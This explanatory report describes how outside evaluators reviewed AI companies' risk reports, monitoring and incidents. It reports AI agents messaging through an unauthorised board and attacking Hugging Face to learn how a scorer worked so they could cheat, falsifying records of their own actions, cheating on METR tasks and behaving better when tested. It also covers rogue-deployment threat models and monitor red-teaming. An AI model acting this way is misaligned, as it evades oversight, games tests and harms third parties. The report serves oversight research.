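None of the public scoring exercises found an invented test result, but they relied heavily on the companies' own documents and would probably have missed one. The victim of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, was another company, which investigated its own systems and had no reason to protect OpenAI. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's research computers, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to notice and report the problem.

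## What reviewers with inside access to AI companies have found

Since 2025, a few outside researchers have been able to see more of what happens inside AI companies than public documents show. In an inside-access review, a company gives outsiders access to non-public documents, systems or models, or lets them interview its staff. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has published several of these reviews. Its researchers have corrected company claims and exposed weak arguments, but they have depended heavily on what the companies told them.

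### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds.

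METR also asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist of assumptions the review would rely on. One concerned the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. If training penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide such reasoning, and people who monitor it will miss the warning signs. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been wrong without anyone lying, and someone who read only the public report would have had no reason to question it.

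The correction still came from Anthropic's own investigation. To check the other answers, METR got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account didn't differ substantially from the company's. If a quarter of the relevant staff had known of a false answer, METR would have had a 75% chance of randomly picking someone who didn't know. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power that went into its newer models. When METR asked whether any whistleblower had raised concerns about the report, Anthropic said nobody had reported a breach of policy related to sabotage, and METR had only that statement to rely on.

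METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be pursuing bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything revealing in its chain of thought. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one lists 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. METR considered the redactions small and justified. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted material about how the models differed in capability, and Anthropic added details to the public version of its report.

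The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic shared its report on 11 February 2026, received METR's draft comments two weeks later, and sent back a revised report on 3 March. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR dropped two significant and six minor issues because of the revision. The public report had five redacted passages. METR thought publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic and give the public little useful information, though Anthropic could have released some information from one of them.

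METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it had two major objections. The model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. Anthropic had also offered little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. According to the system card, five of the 16 had originally said that this was likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR warned that the follow-up might have pressured them, and it couldn't tell how much.

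Some of what Anthropic disclosed privately was unflattering. It told METR that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

METR had some independently sourced data. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, it found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had used different equipment and checks for the two. It also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but METR had it only because Anthropic released the model before the review was finished, so the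 review came too late to influence the decision to release it.

### A correct conclusion with inadequate support

In May 2026, METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

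Much of the criticism again concerned a staff survey. METR thought its results were weak evidence about the overall risk because the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing response as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of the work, which could also be dangerous.

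METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It probably would have disagreed based on the report alone, but more evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Saying only that an outside reviewer agreed with Anthropic would have been true, but would have left out that the company's report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

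Anthropic prepared changes to the section in response, and METR wrote a second review covering them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also draws on evidence from the earlier sabotage review, including the answers to those two dozen questions. METR published both reviews and recommended the original review because it assessed the section as METR first received it. METR had done the same with its two reviews of the sabotage report. This is good practice for any auditor whose client can fix problems before publication, because readers can see both the original problem and the fix.

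Anthropic doesn't have every Risk Report reviewed in this way. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August 2026 edition, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to provide independent oversight, had the authority to request an external review but hadn't.

### Four companies in one assessment

METR widened its approach in early 2026 by examining companies instead of individual models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

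Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved what non-public information it could include. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of whole companies are a much more promising way to assess the risk of misaligned AI than reviews of single models at release. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

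METR's conclusions rested partly on company statements. METR tested the models itself, so it had independent evidence of what the agents could do. Whether the agents could act without being stopped or caught depended on each company's security and monitoring, which METR knew about largely from the company. METR could also draw on an outside test of the monitoring, but only for Anthropic.

The companies couldn't veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval, and made only minor edits in response. By contrast, Anthropic had the power to block METR's March review but didn't use it.

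METR is unusually open about the compromises it made. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, the public report would look the same. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

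METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explains that it depends on good working relationships with them. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions probably didn't change them, but readers would have learned little about which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

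### Working inside the company

The most intrusive reviews take place in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. It identifies a METR exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI later allowed one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to run a similar three-week test, which METR described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). The reviewers found weaknesses in both companies' monitoring.

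After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of them seem to have been trying to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on a test.

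The original plan was a two-day visit. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and shared more data. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, including nearly all those from agents that had used the message board in the period, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR significantly revised and expanded its account as a result. If the team had left after two days, it would have based its findings on a sample OpenAI had chosen.

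OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although by its own account agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. OpenAI and the team agreed not to cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. The team couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or take data directly from OpenAI's systems, but it could ask for more data and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides little evidence of whether OpenAI had been monitoring them as closely as it claimed, which is central to California's lawsuit.

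Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), too much for three people to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement METR considers significantly worse than that of human researchers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. All the cases METR noticed were small tests, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones. AI companies have to protect their logs from the AI systems they describe, as well as from people, who falsified the records in Gujarat and at PIP.

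METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR paraphrased some of the others, and it says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

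OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR's team didn't see the report before publication or check its claims, so METR's investigation shouldn't count as an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

### The pledges by Amodei and Altman

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve AI more slowly. He proposed embedded evaluators to check that companies keep such promises, and wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,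 made a similar pledge the same day.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement and said that METR would publish its results. The company was also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six members, and Anthropic has given them equipment and a place to work in its offices.

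On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each assessor only the resources it needs for a particular question. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny.

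| Embedded assessment | Evaluators | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | Covered only part of the monitoring |
| Hugging Face attack, July and August 2026 | 3 | 6 days | OpenAI set the dates; safeguards out of scope |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | Covered only monitoring |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 | Ongoing | Anthropic can redact some kinds of information |
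| Apollo at OpenAI, from late 2026 | 6 | 4 months | Four agreed claims; restrictions on using what staff say |

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But if an engineer told Apollo that a test never took place, and no document confirmed it, OpenAI could keep that statement out of the report, and readers would learn only that the company had declined to confirm something.

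### Capture, redaction and other objections

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, describes auditors going to staff drinks and coming to see employees almost as friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic at all, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees (which METR has disclosed), and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

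These objections are serious, though METR did publicly reject the support Anthropic gave for its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor of the company they assessed, a detailed public report at least quarterly, and a duty to take serious unresolved problems to the board and eventually to government. These safeguards would help, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. The changes that made Gujarat's auditors accurate included taking this choice away from the factories.

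Chiodo also objects to redaction, saying a company that reserves the right to hold things back in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a similar rule. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators should keep editorial control and tell readers whether redactions matter to the conclusions.

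METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much a company can remove even under rules of this kind. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and METR describes the important omissions, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement because they can't repeat its analysis.

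Even so, METR's access revealed something outsiders couldn't have found. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement wasn't false, but it didn't show readers how close to two Anthropic's own estimate was.

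A shortage of experts will be harder to fix with contract terms. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because nobody can properly audit work they don't understand. By that standard, even six people is a small team for auditing a leading AI company. Charnock and colleagues suggest using several evaluation organisations, sharing methods and writing standard contracts. They expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time. Until then, evaluators who work in a company's offices will have less time to test models before release.

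Models may also behave differently depending on who is using them. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user was. The effects were small on average, but with employees of AI laboratories, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer. Some older models wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, while newer ones no longer do so visibly, according to Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt. An embedded evaluator could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, much as hospitals are slightly safer during inspections.

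Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't think it is being watched. Evaluators with access to a company's logs can do this by reading records of ordinary work from before they arrived. Steinhardt is less convinced, because such samples show only problems that have already happened. Evaluators probably need both the logs and new tests designed to provoke problems, though neither is a complete solution.

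Companies also fear that evaluators will find something embarrassing or illegal, and that only companies that volunteer will face the consequences. Charnock and colleagues reply that exposing such problems is largely the purpose of the evaluation. But they also mention the option of letting a company withdraw before the findings are published, which would repeat the weakness of METR's four-company assessment. Publicly announcing every withdrawal would still let companies leave, while giving outsiders a reason to ask why.

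### Risk arguments, model tests and compliance audits

Reviewing a risk argument, testing a model and auditing compliance have different purposes, though people often call all three "auditing". METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports mainly assessed whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion. Its tests of Opus 4.6 examined what the model could do and how it behaved. A compliance auditor would check whether Anthropic did what its safety framework required, such as running each promised test on time and having the right person approve the release.

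A company can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A compliance auditor checking Anthropic's section on automated research could have confirmed that the company wrote the required report and still missed the poor survey. METR could still have agreed that Opus 4.6 was low-risk if Anthropic had skipped a promised test, because the model's weak abilities and uneventful weeks in public use would have been just as reassuring. A good test result on one version of a model doesn't show that the company tested the next one.

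The inside-access reviews have done part of what a compliance audit would do. METR asked in 2025 whether anyone had reported a breach of Anthropic's policy, and the monitoring tests showed how well particular safeguards worked. But METR didn't take a complete list of the company's models and check whether the company had kept each promise in its framework. Embedded access could raise such an audit above the lowest AI Assurance Level.

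As of early December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have published a full audit of this kind. METR's team at Anthropic could produce something close to the compliance review that Anthropic's policy calls for, since Amodei has pledged that embedded evaluators will check that the company keeps its commitments. The audits due under the White House commitments and the Illinois law are still to come.
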